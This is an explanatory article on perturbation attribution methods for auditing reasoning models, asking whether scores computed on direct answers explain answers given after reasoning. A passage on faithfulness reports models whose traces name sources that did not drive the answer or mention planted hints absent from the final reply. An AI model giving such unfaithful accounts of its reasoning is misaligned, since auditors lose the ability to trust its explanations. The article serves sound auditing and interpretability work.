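# Do attributions computed on direct answers explain what reasoning models do when they think?

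## Direct answers, reasoned answers and attributions

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. By late 2026, the flagship models of three leading developers reasoned by default, and users could no longer switch the reasoning off (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026, *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*).

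People who audit reasoning models often want to know which part of a prompt produced an answer, such as a document in a case file or a line in a medical history. A common method is to remove one part, ask again and see how the answer changes. This takes far less compute when the model answers directly, without reasoning first. It is much less clear whether the result also holds for the answer the same model gives after thinking.

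### How a model scores the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

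The model computes the probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each possible next token. Logits can be negative and need not sum to one, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities, which are positive and do sum to one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support assistant with four possible next tokens. Looking up the order has a logit of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. The corresponding probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

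Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that all the tokens share. Adding 1 to all four scores above would therefore not change any probability. An auditor who sees a single logit rise can't tell from that alone whether the token has become more likely.

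A forward pass is one run of the network over a text, and it produces the logits for every candidate token at once. Hydari and Iqbal stress that this step is not random if the text, the model and the computing conditions stay fixed. Randomness enters afterwards, when the program draws a token.

A direct answer is one that the model gives without writing any working first, so its first token depends only on the prompt. A reasoned answer comes after the model has written hundreds or thousands of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. When the model computes its final answer, it takes both the prompt and the trace as input. The network works the same way in both cases. Developers get the long traces through an extra stage of training on multi-step problems with clear right answers.

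Ariel and colleagues illustrate the difference between direct and reasoned answers with one model and one mathematics question. The question concerned dividing 10 by 2/3, and the correct answer was 3/2. When the researchers began the answer for the model and stopped it a few tokens later, it wrote 10 × 3/2, which was wrong. When they let it work through the problem first, it wrote 218 tokens and gave 3/2. The direct answer was not a random guess, since it contained the right fraction, but it answered a slightly different question.

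### Four sources and one number

Suppose an investment firm is considering a software company and wants to know its customer retention, the share of customers who stay. Four figures turn up in the firm's internal chat:

- A senior partner has the impression that retention is about 85%.
- A bank's research report puts it at 48%.
- The firm's own analyst gets 75%, from 18 months of sales records covering 2,400 accounts.
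- An executive at one of the company's customers passes on a figure of 45%, for large corporate accounts only.

Someone then asks an AI model for its best estimate. Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote this thread and several others for an experiment on how models weigh sources, reported in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. The model's answers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

When the model has to answer at once, it gives 75, its direct answer. When it can reason first, it writes a trace of a few hundred words. It lists the four figures, notes that the partner offered no data and that the executive's 45% leaves out smaller customers, and considers a plain average but rejects it. It then gives 70, a reasoned answer. On another run the model might focus on the bank's report and answer 62, because the program samples the tokens of the trace at random. The prompt therefore has a distribution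 of reasoned answers, and each run produces one sample from it.

The auditor wants to know which of the four sources moved the model's estimate.

### Removing a source and reading the change

A perturbation attribution is a score for one part of the input. The auditor computes it by removing or altering that part and measuring how the output changes. The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time. Here the auditor deletes the analyst's message, runs the model on the rest of the thread, and compares the output with the one from the full thread. The auditor then restores that message and does the same with the partner's message and each of the others.

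The output must be a number, such as the probability of the original answer. In the table below, a positive attribution means that the source made the answer 75 more likely.

| Message removed | Most likely direct answer | Probability of 75 | Attribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 63% | |
| Analyst (75%) | 60 | 12% | +51 |
| Partner (85%) | 75 | 48% | +15 |
| Bank (48%) | 75 | 69% | −6 |
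| Customer (45%) | 75 | 70% | −7 |

The analyst's message has by far the most influence. The partner's row shows why auditors prefer to work with scores. Removing the partner's message lowers the probability by 15 points, but the model still answers 75, so someone reading only the printed answers would conclude that the partner had no influence.

The two low figures may be misleading because the bank and the customer say nearly the same thing. When one is removed, the other still pulls the estimate down, so each gets a small score even if the pair matters a good deal. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Jevidence* when they used leave-one-out to find the passages of a document that support an answer. Duplicate evidence was one of the cases where leave-one-out did worse than their own method, a predictor they trained on leave-one-out scores.

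They also distinguish information that influenced a model from information that is relevant to the question. An attribution concerns only influence, so the table would look the same if the analyst had made up the 75%.

The choice of score matters too. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) showed six small, older models an irrelevant number, then asked them questions such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. Each model's estimate was the average of every answer from 0% to 100%, weighted by the probability the model gave it, so the models didn't write anything. A higher irrelevant number usually raised the estimate. Valencia-Clavijo then computed attributions by removing four parts of the prompt in every combination. The irrelevant number's attribution did not always rise with the estimate, and in GPT-Neo-125M it often fell as the estimate rose.

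Part of the reason is probably that the two scores measure different things. Valencia-Clavijo averaged the attributions over all 101 answers. That average rises when the number makes the model more likely to write percentages in general, but it does not necessarily rise when high percentages become more likely at the expense of low ones. An auditor therefore has to report which score an attribution came from.

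The most obvious reason for taking all this from direct answers is that it requires less computation. The table needs five forward passes, one for the full thread and one for each deletion. The number grows with the number of parts. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) note in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that scoring every token separately in a prompt of *n* tokens takes *n* evaluations, and they look for ways to use fewer. Reasoning still requires far more computation. If a trace runs to 1,000 tokens and the auditor wants 20 traces for each of the five versions of the thread, the model has to make about 100,000 passes. Programs store their work on earlier tokens, so each later pass takes less computation than the first. This makes the true gap smaller than those figures suggest, but it is still very large. Cheng and colleagues switched thinking off in their models to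 save computation.

The other reason is noise. Suppose the reasoned answers to one version of the thread typically differ from their average by 5 points. With 20 answers, the average is uncertain by about 1.1 points, and the difference between two such averages by about 1.6. A source that shifts the estimate by 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The scores behind a direct answer involve no random sampling, though Hydari and Iqbal warn that a commercial service can return slightly different probabilities for the same prompt, for instance because of other requests it is processing.

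Sampling also causes problems for some of the more elaborate methods, such as the Shapley value. This technique from game theory averages the effect of each part of the prompt over all combinations of the other parts, and the resulting scores should add up to the prompt's total effect. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove in *llmSHAP* that this guarantee fails if the program samples a new output each time the same combination comes up, because two outputs that should cancel may differ.

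### Three questions

With a direct-answer attribution in hand, an auditor could be trying to settle any of these:

1. Does the model give the same answer after reasoning as it gives at once?
2. Do the same inputs cause both answers?
3. Does the trace name the inputs that caused the reasoned answer?

They are easy to run together, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

Reasoning often changes a model's answer, and this is the easiest difference to check. Ariel and colleagues found that Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, scored 16.0 percentage points higher on competition mathematics with written working than when they forced it to answer at once. Its answer must therefore have changed on at least 16% of the questions, and on more if reasoning also made some right answers wrong.

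*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a much wider gap for another model, Kimi-K2.5, which got 2% of mathematics problems right when asked for the answer alone and 96% with reasoning. The 2% figure may be unreliable, because the same model scored 3% when asked to call a text positive or negative, where guessing would score about 50%. Many of its replies probably contained no usable answer, even though the researchers tried three wordings of the request to rule that out. Either way, an attribution computed on such replies would explain something the model does not produce in ordinary use.

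Even when the direct and reasoned answers agree, the inputs may influence them differently. Suppose the model in the running example says 75 both when it answers directly and after nearly every trace. In the trace, it may have noted that nobody had checked the analyst's figure, set that figure aside, and subtracted ten points from the partner's 85% to correct for optimism. Deleting the analyst's message would then change the reasoned answer little and deleting the partner's would change it a lot, the reverse of what the table shows. Inputs can also have the same influence on two different answers. For example, a direct answer of 75 and a reasoned answer of 70 may both depend on the analyst's figure, with the trace only lowering the number slightly.

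A reasoning trace can be unfaithful even though it is written in plain words. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the answer. The model may write that it relies on the analyst when it was actually swayed by the partner's message. It may also express a doubt that has no effect. Pradhan and Goley quote traces in which the model calls the analyst's statistics suspiciously precise and then adopts the analyst's number anyway.

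What an auditor finds also depends on whether they read the reasoning trace or only the final reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the prompt. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its final reply, and in 0.5% it did the reverse. An auditor who read only the replies would have missed most of the hints. But finding a hint in the trace doesn't prove that it changed the answer, because a model can mention a hint without using it.

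Attributions are also explanations, so the same standard applies to them. The table above is a fair account of why the model answers 75 when it has to answer at once, because the auditor produced it by testing what changes that answer. It may or may not explain the answer the model gives after a few hundred words of reasoning. To find out, someone has to delete the analyst's message and let the model reason again.

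## Obtaining a direct answer from a reasoning model

The attributions in the retention example started from a direct answer of 75, but an auditor may have to do more than ask to get such an answer from a reasoning model. The auditor can request the answer alone, switch off the model's thinking, give it a thinking section that is already closed, or write the first words of its answer.

An auditor gets a requested direct answer by asking the model for only the answer, though the model may reason anyway. The auditor gets a forced direct answer by writing the opening of the model's response and stopping the model before it has room to reason. The two answers can differ greatly, even for the same model and question.

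### Asking for the answer alone

The auditor adds a line such as "Give only the final answer, without any working" to the ordinary prompt, then reads the reply or the probabilities of its first token. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so this input is not unusual, but many models write out their working anyway.

Ariel and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested 29 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, with up to 35 billion parameters and any built-in thinking mode turned off. The questions covered grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, and puzzles of logic and language. Each model answered under three conditions:

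- With chain of thought, the prompt asked it to reason step by step.
- For a requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without working.
- For a forced answer, the researchers wrote the opening of an answer box in the model's reply and let it add at most 16 tokens.

A requested answer counted as long if it ran past the same 16 tokens. On average, 43% of requested answers were long on each set of mathematics questions and 32% on the puzzles. On grade-school mathematics, some models never gave a long answer and others always did. Length also depended on the wording of the request. With no instruction about showing working, every reply to the grade-school questions was long. Even with the strictest wording, which ended "Do not show any working under any circumstances", models gave long answers a third of the time.

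A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning, since some models only restate the question. The researchers had another language model read 2,525 of the requested answers and look for a step toward the solution. It found such a step in 68% of the long answers on competition mathematics and 44% on the puzzles, but in at most 1% of short answers. Overall, roughly 29% of the requested answers on competition mathematics and 14% on the puzzles contain such a step.

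Those steps improved accuracy on competition mathematics. Long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models got only 17.7% right when forced to answer and 46.9% when told to reason step by step. In accuracy, the long requested answers were therefore closer to reasoned answers than to direct ones.

Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the study, gained 16.0 points from reasoning when compared with its forced answers, but only 2.7 points when compared with its requested answers. Of the requested answers, 79% were long, and most already included some reasoning. An auditor who saw only the smaller gain might wrongly conclude that reasoning hardly affects this model.

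Models were more likely to write out their reasoning on harder questions, which can also distort attributions. Suppose the retention question becomes harder when the auditor deletes the analyst's message. The model might then reason before answering on that version of the thread but answer immediately on the others. Its answer would change partly because the message was missing and partly because of the added reasoning, but the attribution would assign the whole change to the analyst.

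### Switching thinking off

Some models have a built-in switch for turning reasoning on or off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually create one by adding a control token to the prompt and fine-tuning the model on examples with and without reasoning traces. In the no-think mode of the Qwen3 models, the reply begins with an empty thinking section, so the model has seen this kind of input in training. The auditor reads the answer that follows the empty section.

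The switch removes the separate trace, but the model can still work through the problem in its reply. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on examples with traces, one on examples without them, and one on a mixture. On competition mathematics, the copy trained without traces wrote 430 tokens per reply, far more than it takes to state an answer. The copy trained on the mixture wrote 2,971 in its no-think mode. Its replies contained words such as "wait" and "hmm" 64,622 times, whereas the copy trained without traces never used them. The researchers call this carryover of habits from the thinking mode into the no-think mode "leakage".

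They also asked a judge model to read no-think replies from three released Qwen3 models, and it found reasoning in 92–100% of the replies. The prompt in their worked example weakens this evidence because it told the model to reason step by step, so the reasoning may only show that the model followed instructions. The released Qwen3-8B also used far fewer hesitation words than the mixed copy. Across the competition test, it used 646 with thinking off and 83,703 with thinking on.

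*Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, gave each mode its own copy of part of the weights. On a hard mathematics competition, a Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 0.35 hesitation words per no-think reply, compared with 6.01 after ordinary fine-tuning. The replies still averaged 4,101 tokens, so even a cleanly separated no-think mode can be far from a direct answer in the auditor's sense.

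Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested more directly whether models can leave out their reasoning. They ran six models with thinking off, or at its lowest setting if it couldn't be turned off, and had a judge check the text before the answer for an explicit step of inference. They then added an instruction to give the final answer directly, without any reasoning.

| Type of question | Replies with visible inference, thinking off | The same, with the instruction added |
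|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The middle column shows that an auditor can't rely on the switch alone. It doesn't show that the models ignored instructions, since those prompts never asked them to omit their working. The last column is stronger evidence of that, because the models were clearly instructed to omit it and still reasoned in most replies to open-ended questions. The instruction also lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled.

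The retention question is open-ended, so it belongs to the most difficult group. An auditor could turn it into a yes-or-no question, such as whether retention is about 75%. When Lei and colleagues changed a set of mathematics questions from multiple-choice to yes-or-no, Qwen3-32B's visible inference fell from 87% to 37%, and accuracy barely changed. In the retention thread, however, the proposed figure would act as a fifth source. The anchoring experiment described earlier showed that even an irrelevant number in the prompt can move a model's estimate.

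Reasoning cannot be turned off in some flagship models. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject any request to disable thinking. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 allows this except at the two highest effort settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models that cannot run without reasoning, though GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can. Google Cloud's *Thinking* lists the same restriction for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It adds that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash may include reasoning-style text in its output even with thinking set to zero.

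The OpenAI restriction also affects attributions because developers can request token probabilities only when reasoning is off. An auditor of GPT-6 Astra therefore can't get these probabilities through this interface and has to work from the answers themselves.

### Closing an empty thinking block

Many open-weight reasoning models write their reasoning trace between an opening and a closing marker. An auditor running such a model can start its reply with both markers and nothing between them. The model then continues from the point where its thinking would normally end, and the auditor reads the text that follows or the probabilities for its first token.

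This closely matches Qwen3's no-think mode, so Qwen3 was trained on it. A model trained to think on every question was probably trained on few or no empty blocks. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested a variant in which the block contains a short sentence stating that the thinking is finished. *AdaptThink* (2025) simplified this by forcing the model to produce the closing marker as its first token.

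Both papers were about saving computation, so they let the model write out a solution after the block. Skipping the block did at least as well as full thinking when the researchers allowed many attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. This is weak evidence about direct answers, since the model could still work through the problem in the solution.

Some models also resume thinking after the thinking block is closed. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes research that found two forms of this. In one, the model reasons further and then writes a second closing marker. In the other, it never writes a second marker, so a program that searches for one would miss the extra reasoning. An auditor can also let the model write part of a real trace before closing the block, but that is a separate test that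 measures how an answer develops during reasoning.

### Writing the opening of the answer

To force an answer, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, for example "The answer is" followed by the opening of an answer box. The model receives the prompt followed by what looks like its own unfinished sentence. The auditor then reads the probabilities of the next token, or lets the model generate a few tokens and reads those. Ariel et al. and Lei et al. both turned thinking off before adding the opening. Pradhan and Goley also started the model's replies in part of their four-source study, to capture what it does before any reasoning.

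The accuracy of forced answers changes little with the wording of the request. Ariel and colleagues tried six wordings, from no instruction about working to a ban on it, and accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%. It is less certain whether the model behaves normally when forced to answer, because models learn to continue replies that they began themselves, and a reasoning model may rarely begin one by committing to an answer.

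When Lei and colleagues tested this method on four models, accuracy on open-ended questions was 83.8% with thinking off and 32.8% when the researchers began the reply. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by only 9 points. A drop like this could occur because the model can no longer work in writing, which is what an auditor who wants a direct answer intends. The strange opening may also have disturbed the model, an effect the auditor does not want.

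The results from Ariel and colleagues help to separate these. They compared forced answers with short requested answers to the same questions, both without written working. On competition mathematics, 27.9% of the forced answers were right, compared with 24.3% of the short requested ones. For most models, then, the opening seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all, and the large losses come mainly from the missing working.

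Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was a clear exception. It gave long answers to only 4% of the competition questions, so its requested answers contained almost no reasoning. Yet under a scoring rule that ignored formatting mistakes, it unexpectedly scored higher when the researchers began the reply (50.7%) than when they asked for the answer (36.2%). Because the opening changed the answers, attributions computed on its forced answers could easily differ from those computed on its requested ones.

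A forced answer can also contain reasoning. Lei and colleagues let the model keep writing after the opening, and some replies contained reasoning inside the answer box. Others left the box empty, or gave an answer and then revised it. A limit of 16 tokens prevents most of this but still leaves room for a short calculation. In the fraction problem described earlier, the forced answer of 10 × 3/2 took 12 tokens and reads more like a line of working than a final answer.

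Auditors also need to be able to write the start of the model's reply. Qwen4-Max is available through an interface that allows this, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that both models return an error when someone tries it. In Anthropic's tests, an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. A tight token limit doesn't help either, because thinking counts toward the limit and the reply can end before the answer appears.

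An auditor could still run Fable 5.2 at low effort and keep only the replies without a thinking block. According to Anthropic's documentation, its models can skip thinking on simple requests. But this would select for prompts that are easy for the model. If deleting a message made the question harder, the auditor would keep fewer replies to the shortened prompt.

### When the first token and the text disagree

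Reading an answer from token probabilities already caused problems before reasoning models appeared. Researchers often scored multiple-choice tests by treating the most probable first token among A, B, C and D as the model's choice. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared this choice with the option that six chat models gave in their full replies.

The two often disagreed. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the mismatch was over 60% on a set of opinion questions. On a general knowledge test, the mismatch ranged from 9% to 51% and was lower for larger models in the same family. One reason is that chat models may open with a word such as "Sure", or refuse to answer. A ranking of the four letters always puts one first, even when the model was unlikely to begin with any of them.

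Telling the models to start with a single letter usually reduced the problem but did not remove it. Showing them an example of the format could make it worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b-Chat, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. Solved examples are another way to get short replies. Ariel and colleagues found that five of them cut the share of long answers on grade-school mathematics from 43.7% to 4.0%, but the answers in those examples may also influence the answer the auditor wants to explain.

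In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested which of the two readings was more stable by reordering the options and introducing small changes such as typing errors. Where the readings often disagreed, the written answers changed less than the first-token choices. Part of the problem was the letter's position. Gemma-7b usually began with "Answer:", so its choice came at the third token, but reading the letter from that position helped only slightly.

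*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) proposes to fix first-token predictions by writing the opening of the model's reply so that the option comes next. This forces the model to give an answer at that point instead of only asking it to.

### Choosing between them

A requested answer may already contain reasoning, while the opening used to force an answer may put the model in an unfamiliar state and change what it says. When the auditor can run the model, the forced answer is usually the better start for attributions, because it gives a score without sampling and depends much less on the wording of the request. Three checks can show whether either answer is usable. The auditor should run them on every version of the prompt, because each attribution compares two versions.

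**Answer length.** In the retention example, a bare answer takes only a few tokens, so a much longer reply is worth checking for reasoning. The count should include hidden thinking. Ariel and colleagues checked for this with Qwen4-Max by confirming that the provider had billed no reasoning tokens. Length is less useful when correct answers are long. On questions whose answers were often long names, only 20% of the replies over 16 tokens contained reasoning.

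**Probability on valid options.** Suppose the model begins its reply with "Based" 90% of the time and with a number only 2% of the time. If the auditor rescales the probabilities of the numbers to add up to 100%, 75 may look like a confident answer, and the attribution would then describe a reply the model almost never gives. The auditor can detect this by checking the total probability on all valid answers before rescaling. The same check is useful after a forced opening, where a low total may mean that the model is starting a calculation or about to leave the box empty. Software that permits only valid answers will hide the problem unless the auditor records the total first.

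**Agreement with sampled text.** The auditor asks for the answer alone, say 20 times, discards the replies that contain working, and compares the rest with the forced answer. In the earlier table the model gave 75 a probability of 63%, so around 12 or 13 of 20 short replies should be 75. If most are 60, the opening has probably changed the answer. This check needs enough short replies. A model like Qwen4-Max, which wrote at length on about four in five competition questions, would give few, probably on the easier questions.

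## Computing the attribution, and what reasoning adds to it

Once an auditor has a usable direct answer, they run the model on edited versions of the prompt. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a framework covering many attribution methods, separates three choices in this step: how to remove a part of the prompt, which output to measure, and how to turn the measurements into one score per part. Reasoned answers are harder to attribute because editing the prompt can also change what the model writes before it answers.

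### Leave-one-out

The method used on the retention thread can be written as a formula. Call the full prompt x and the answer y, and let f(x) be the score the model gives to y, such as its probability. If the auditor divides x into n parts, then for each part i

attribution of i = f(x) − f(x without i)

The answer y stays the same throughout, even if another answer becomes more probable than y once a part is removed. If y has several tokens, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens of y in place.

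Leave-one-out depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. One faster method works backwards through the calculation, splitting the credit equally at each multiplication. It gives 2, 3 and 4 credits of 6, 6 and 12 if the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

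The method needs n + 1 forward passes, which takes a lot of computation for a long document. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes several ways to reduce that computation. Storing the model's work on the text before the removed part saves about half of it. An auditor can also remove whole paragraphs first, then score single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered, or compute the scores on a smaller model from the same family. Together, these techniques were sometimes more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out. Auditors of reasoning models should be cautious about using a smaller model, because it means explaining one model's answer with another model's direct scores.

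### Shapley values for parts that interact

Leave-one-out gives duplicate parts too little credit, and it can give too much to parts that depend on each other. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two passages, one saying that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. The conclusion that Alice is taller than Charlie needs both. If its probability is 1 with both passages and 0 otherwise, each passage gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the total effect.

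Shapley values avoid both problems by testing each part in the company of every possible set of other parts. Let v(S) be the score of y when the prompt contains only the parts in the set S. The Shapley value of part i is

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The second bracket is the change in score when i joins the set. The first bracket is a weight, and it is easiest to understand by imagining that the auditor adds the parts to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order. The weight is the probability that the parts in S, and no others, are already there when i arrives. The Shapley value is therefore the average change on i's arrival, over all possible orders. In the example about heights, each passage arrives second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

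In the retention thread, the probability of the answer 75 was 63% with both the bank's and the customer's messages present, 69% without the bank's and 70% without the customer's. Suppose it rises to 88% when the auditor removes both. Keeping the analyst's and partner's messages in place leaves only two orders to consider:

| Order of adding | Change from the bank's message | Change from the customer's message |
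|---|---|---|
| Bank, then customer | 88 to 70: −18 | 70 to 63: −7 |
| Customer, then bank | 69 to 63: −6 | 88 to 69: −19 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −12 | −13 |

The two Shapley values add up to −25 points, the full effect of the pair. The leave-one-out scores, −6 and −7, add up to only about half of that.

An auditor can also measure the overlap with a score for pairs used in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026). Here the score equals v(both) − v(bank only) − v(customer only) + v(neither), or 63 − 70 − 69 + 88 = 12 points. It is positive because the second low figure lowers the probability of 75 by 12 points less than it would alone.

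Exact Shapley values require a score for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets, which is 16 for the four messages but more than a million for 20. In practice, auditors estimate the values by sampling some of the orders. They can also remove random sets of parts and fit a simpler model to the results. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear model whose weights serve as the attributions. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences, because only a few sentences affected the answer. Thies and colleagues instead fit decision trees, which can represent interactions that a linear model leaves out.

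Attribution takes even more computation when the model reasons. With 20 traces of 1,000 tokens for each of the 16 sets, the four messages would require about 320,000 forward passes instead of 16. Sampling the answers also breaks the guarantee that Shapley values add up to the total effect. Naudot and colleagues restore it by storing one result for each set and reusing it whenever that set comes up. The stored result can still be inaccurate if it comes from too few traces.

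### Probability or log-odds

So far the score has been a probability, but Liu and colleagues use its logarithm, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), also called the logit-scaled probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose log-odds because a linear model can predict any number, so it fits them more easily than probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. The log-odds are not the same as the raw logit the language model computes for a token.

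For leave-one-out on a single prompt, the choice between probability and log-odds affects only the sizes of the scores, not their order. Suppose y has a probability of 0.99, which falls to 0.90 without part A and to 0.50 without part B. B's attribution is more than five times A's in probability (0.49 against 0.09) but only about twice A's in log-odds (4.60 against 2.40). B ranks above A on both scales because both comparisons start from 0.99 and log-odds always rise with probability.

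Shapley values average changes that start from different probabilities, so their order and even their signs can depend on whether the changes are measured in probability or log-odds. For example, suppose adding part A raises the probability of y from 0.01 to 0.05 when part B is absent, but lowers it from 0.60 to 0.50 when B is present. A's Shapley value is −0.03 in probability and +0.62 in log-odds. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports that both the order and the signs can reverse in a simple statistical model, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also reports that the ranking of features differed between the two scales.

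### Deleting, masking and replacing

An auditor can take the analyst's message out of the thread in several ways, and each one tests something different:

- **Deleting** the message shows what the model answers when the analyst has said nothing.
- **Masking** it, for example with "[message hidden]", shows what the model answers when it can tell that a message exists but can't read it.
- **Replacing** 75% with 60% shows how much the answer depends on the figure, given that the analyst has reported one.

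Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that every importance score compares the real input with an invented alternative, which is often unlike anything in the model's training data. If a model has never seen a mask token, its response to one depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. They recommend training the model on inputs with many tokens removed, but someone auditing a finished model can rarely do this.

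According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), this affects ordinary language models because training to predict the next token never teaches them a token that means "no information here", so a padding token or a blank is unfamiliar input.

Unfamiliar input can also push predictions in one direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image model that found a tumor in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant areas, it switched to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS". A small correction to the model's output scores reduced the bias. The correction may also hide some real effects, since it moves predictions on edited inputs toward the predictions on the originals.

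Deletion has its own side effects, because it shifts the position of all later text and the program has to split the edited text into tokens again. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both by leaving the tokens in place and stopping the model from attending to them. A reasoning model must also be kept from attending to them while it writes its trace, or information from the hidden message could reach the answer through the trace.

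Different methods can give quite different results. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared deleting a word from a sentence with masking it after a language model had processed the sentence. The effects measured by the two methods agreed moderately for sentiment strength and only weakly for the probability of each sentiment class. One reason is that the model's representations of the other words still contained information about the masked word.

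Deleting a message from a thread usually leaves the most natural prompt, as long as no later message refers to the missing one. A placeholder is riskier when the model reasons, because the model may speculate in its trace about why a message is hidden. The auditor should make the same edit for direct and reasoned answers, since otherwise a difference between the attributions could come from the different edits.

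### Adding up over traces

The same subtraction works for reasoned answers, but the score is harder to obtain. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, write the probability of the reasoned answer as

p(y|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) π(y|x,z)

where z is a trace, π(z|x) is the probability that the model writes z when given the prompt x, and π(y|x,z) is the probability that it then answers y. The sum covers every possible trace. That is far too many to calculate, so an auditor samples some traces and counts how often they end in y. Zhou and colleagues note that p(y|x) is different from the model's probability of y without thinking. If ∅ stands for an empty trace, the direct answer has probability π(y|x,∅).

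The auditor needs new traces for the original prompt as well as for the edited one, because comparing new runs with a single recorded run can give misleading scores. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives the example of a chain of four random steps whose first step has no influence on the outcome. The outcome was 1 in the recorded run, but averaged 0.5 when the first step and everything after it ran again. The first step therefore got a score of −0.5, the same as the step that mattered most, although the change came entirely from running the later steps again.

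### Splitting the change in two

Let x′ be the prompt with one part removed. Removing that part can change the answer in two ways. It can change which traces the model writes, and it can change how the model answers after a given trace. To separate them, suppose the model writes its trace with the full prompt x, and the auditor then removes the part just before the model answers. The probability of y in this mixed case is Σ_z π(z|x) π(y|x′,z). Subtracting this quantity from p(y|x) − p(y|x′) and adding it back gives

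p(y|x) − p(y|x′) = Σ_z π(z|x) [π(y|x,z) − π(y|x′,z)] + Σ_z [π(z|x) − π(z|x′)] π(y|x′,z)

The first sum is the direct effect. It uses the traces the model writes with the full prompt and changes only the prompt the model sees while answering. The second sum is the mediated effect, which keeps the answering prompt at x′ and changes only the traces.

These terms come from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines them in a way that also works for nonlinear systems, such as language models. Medical researchers can't observe what would happen to a patient who took a drug but whose body responded as if they had not. An auditor can create the same kind of mixed case with a language model by pasting the trace from one prompt after a different prompt.

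The resulting input may still be odd. If the auditor deletes the analyst's message but keeps a trace that discusses it, the input includes comments on a missing message. Mahale recommends checking how likely the model is to produce the pasted text itself. In the four-step chain, that probability was only about one in ten in the cases that mattered.

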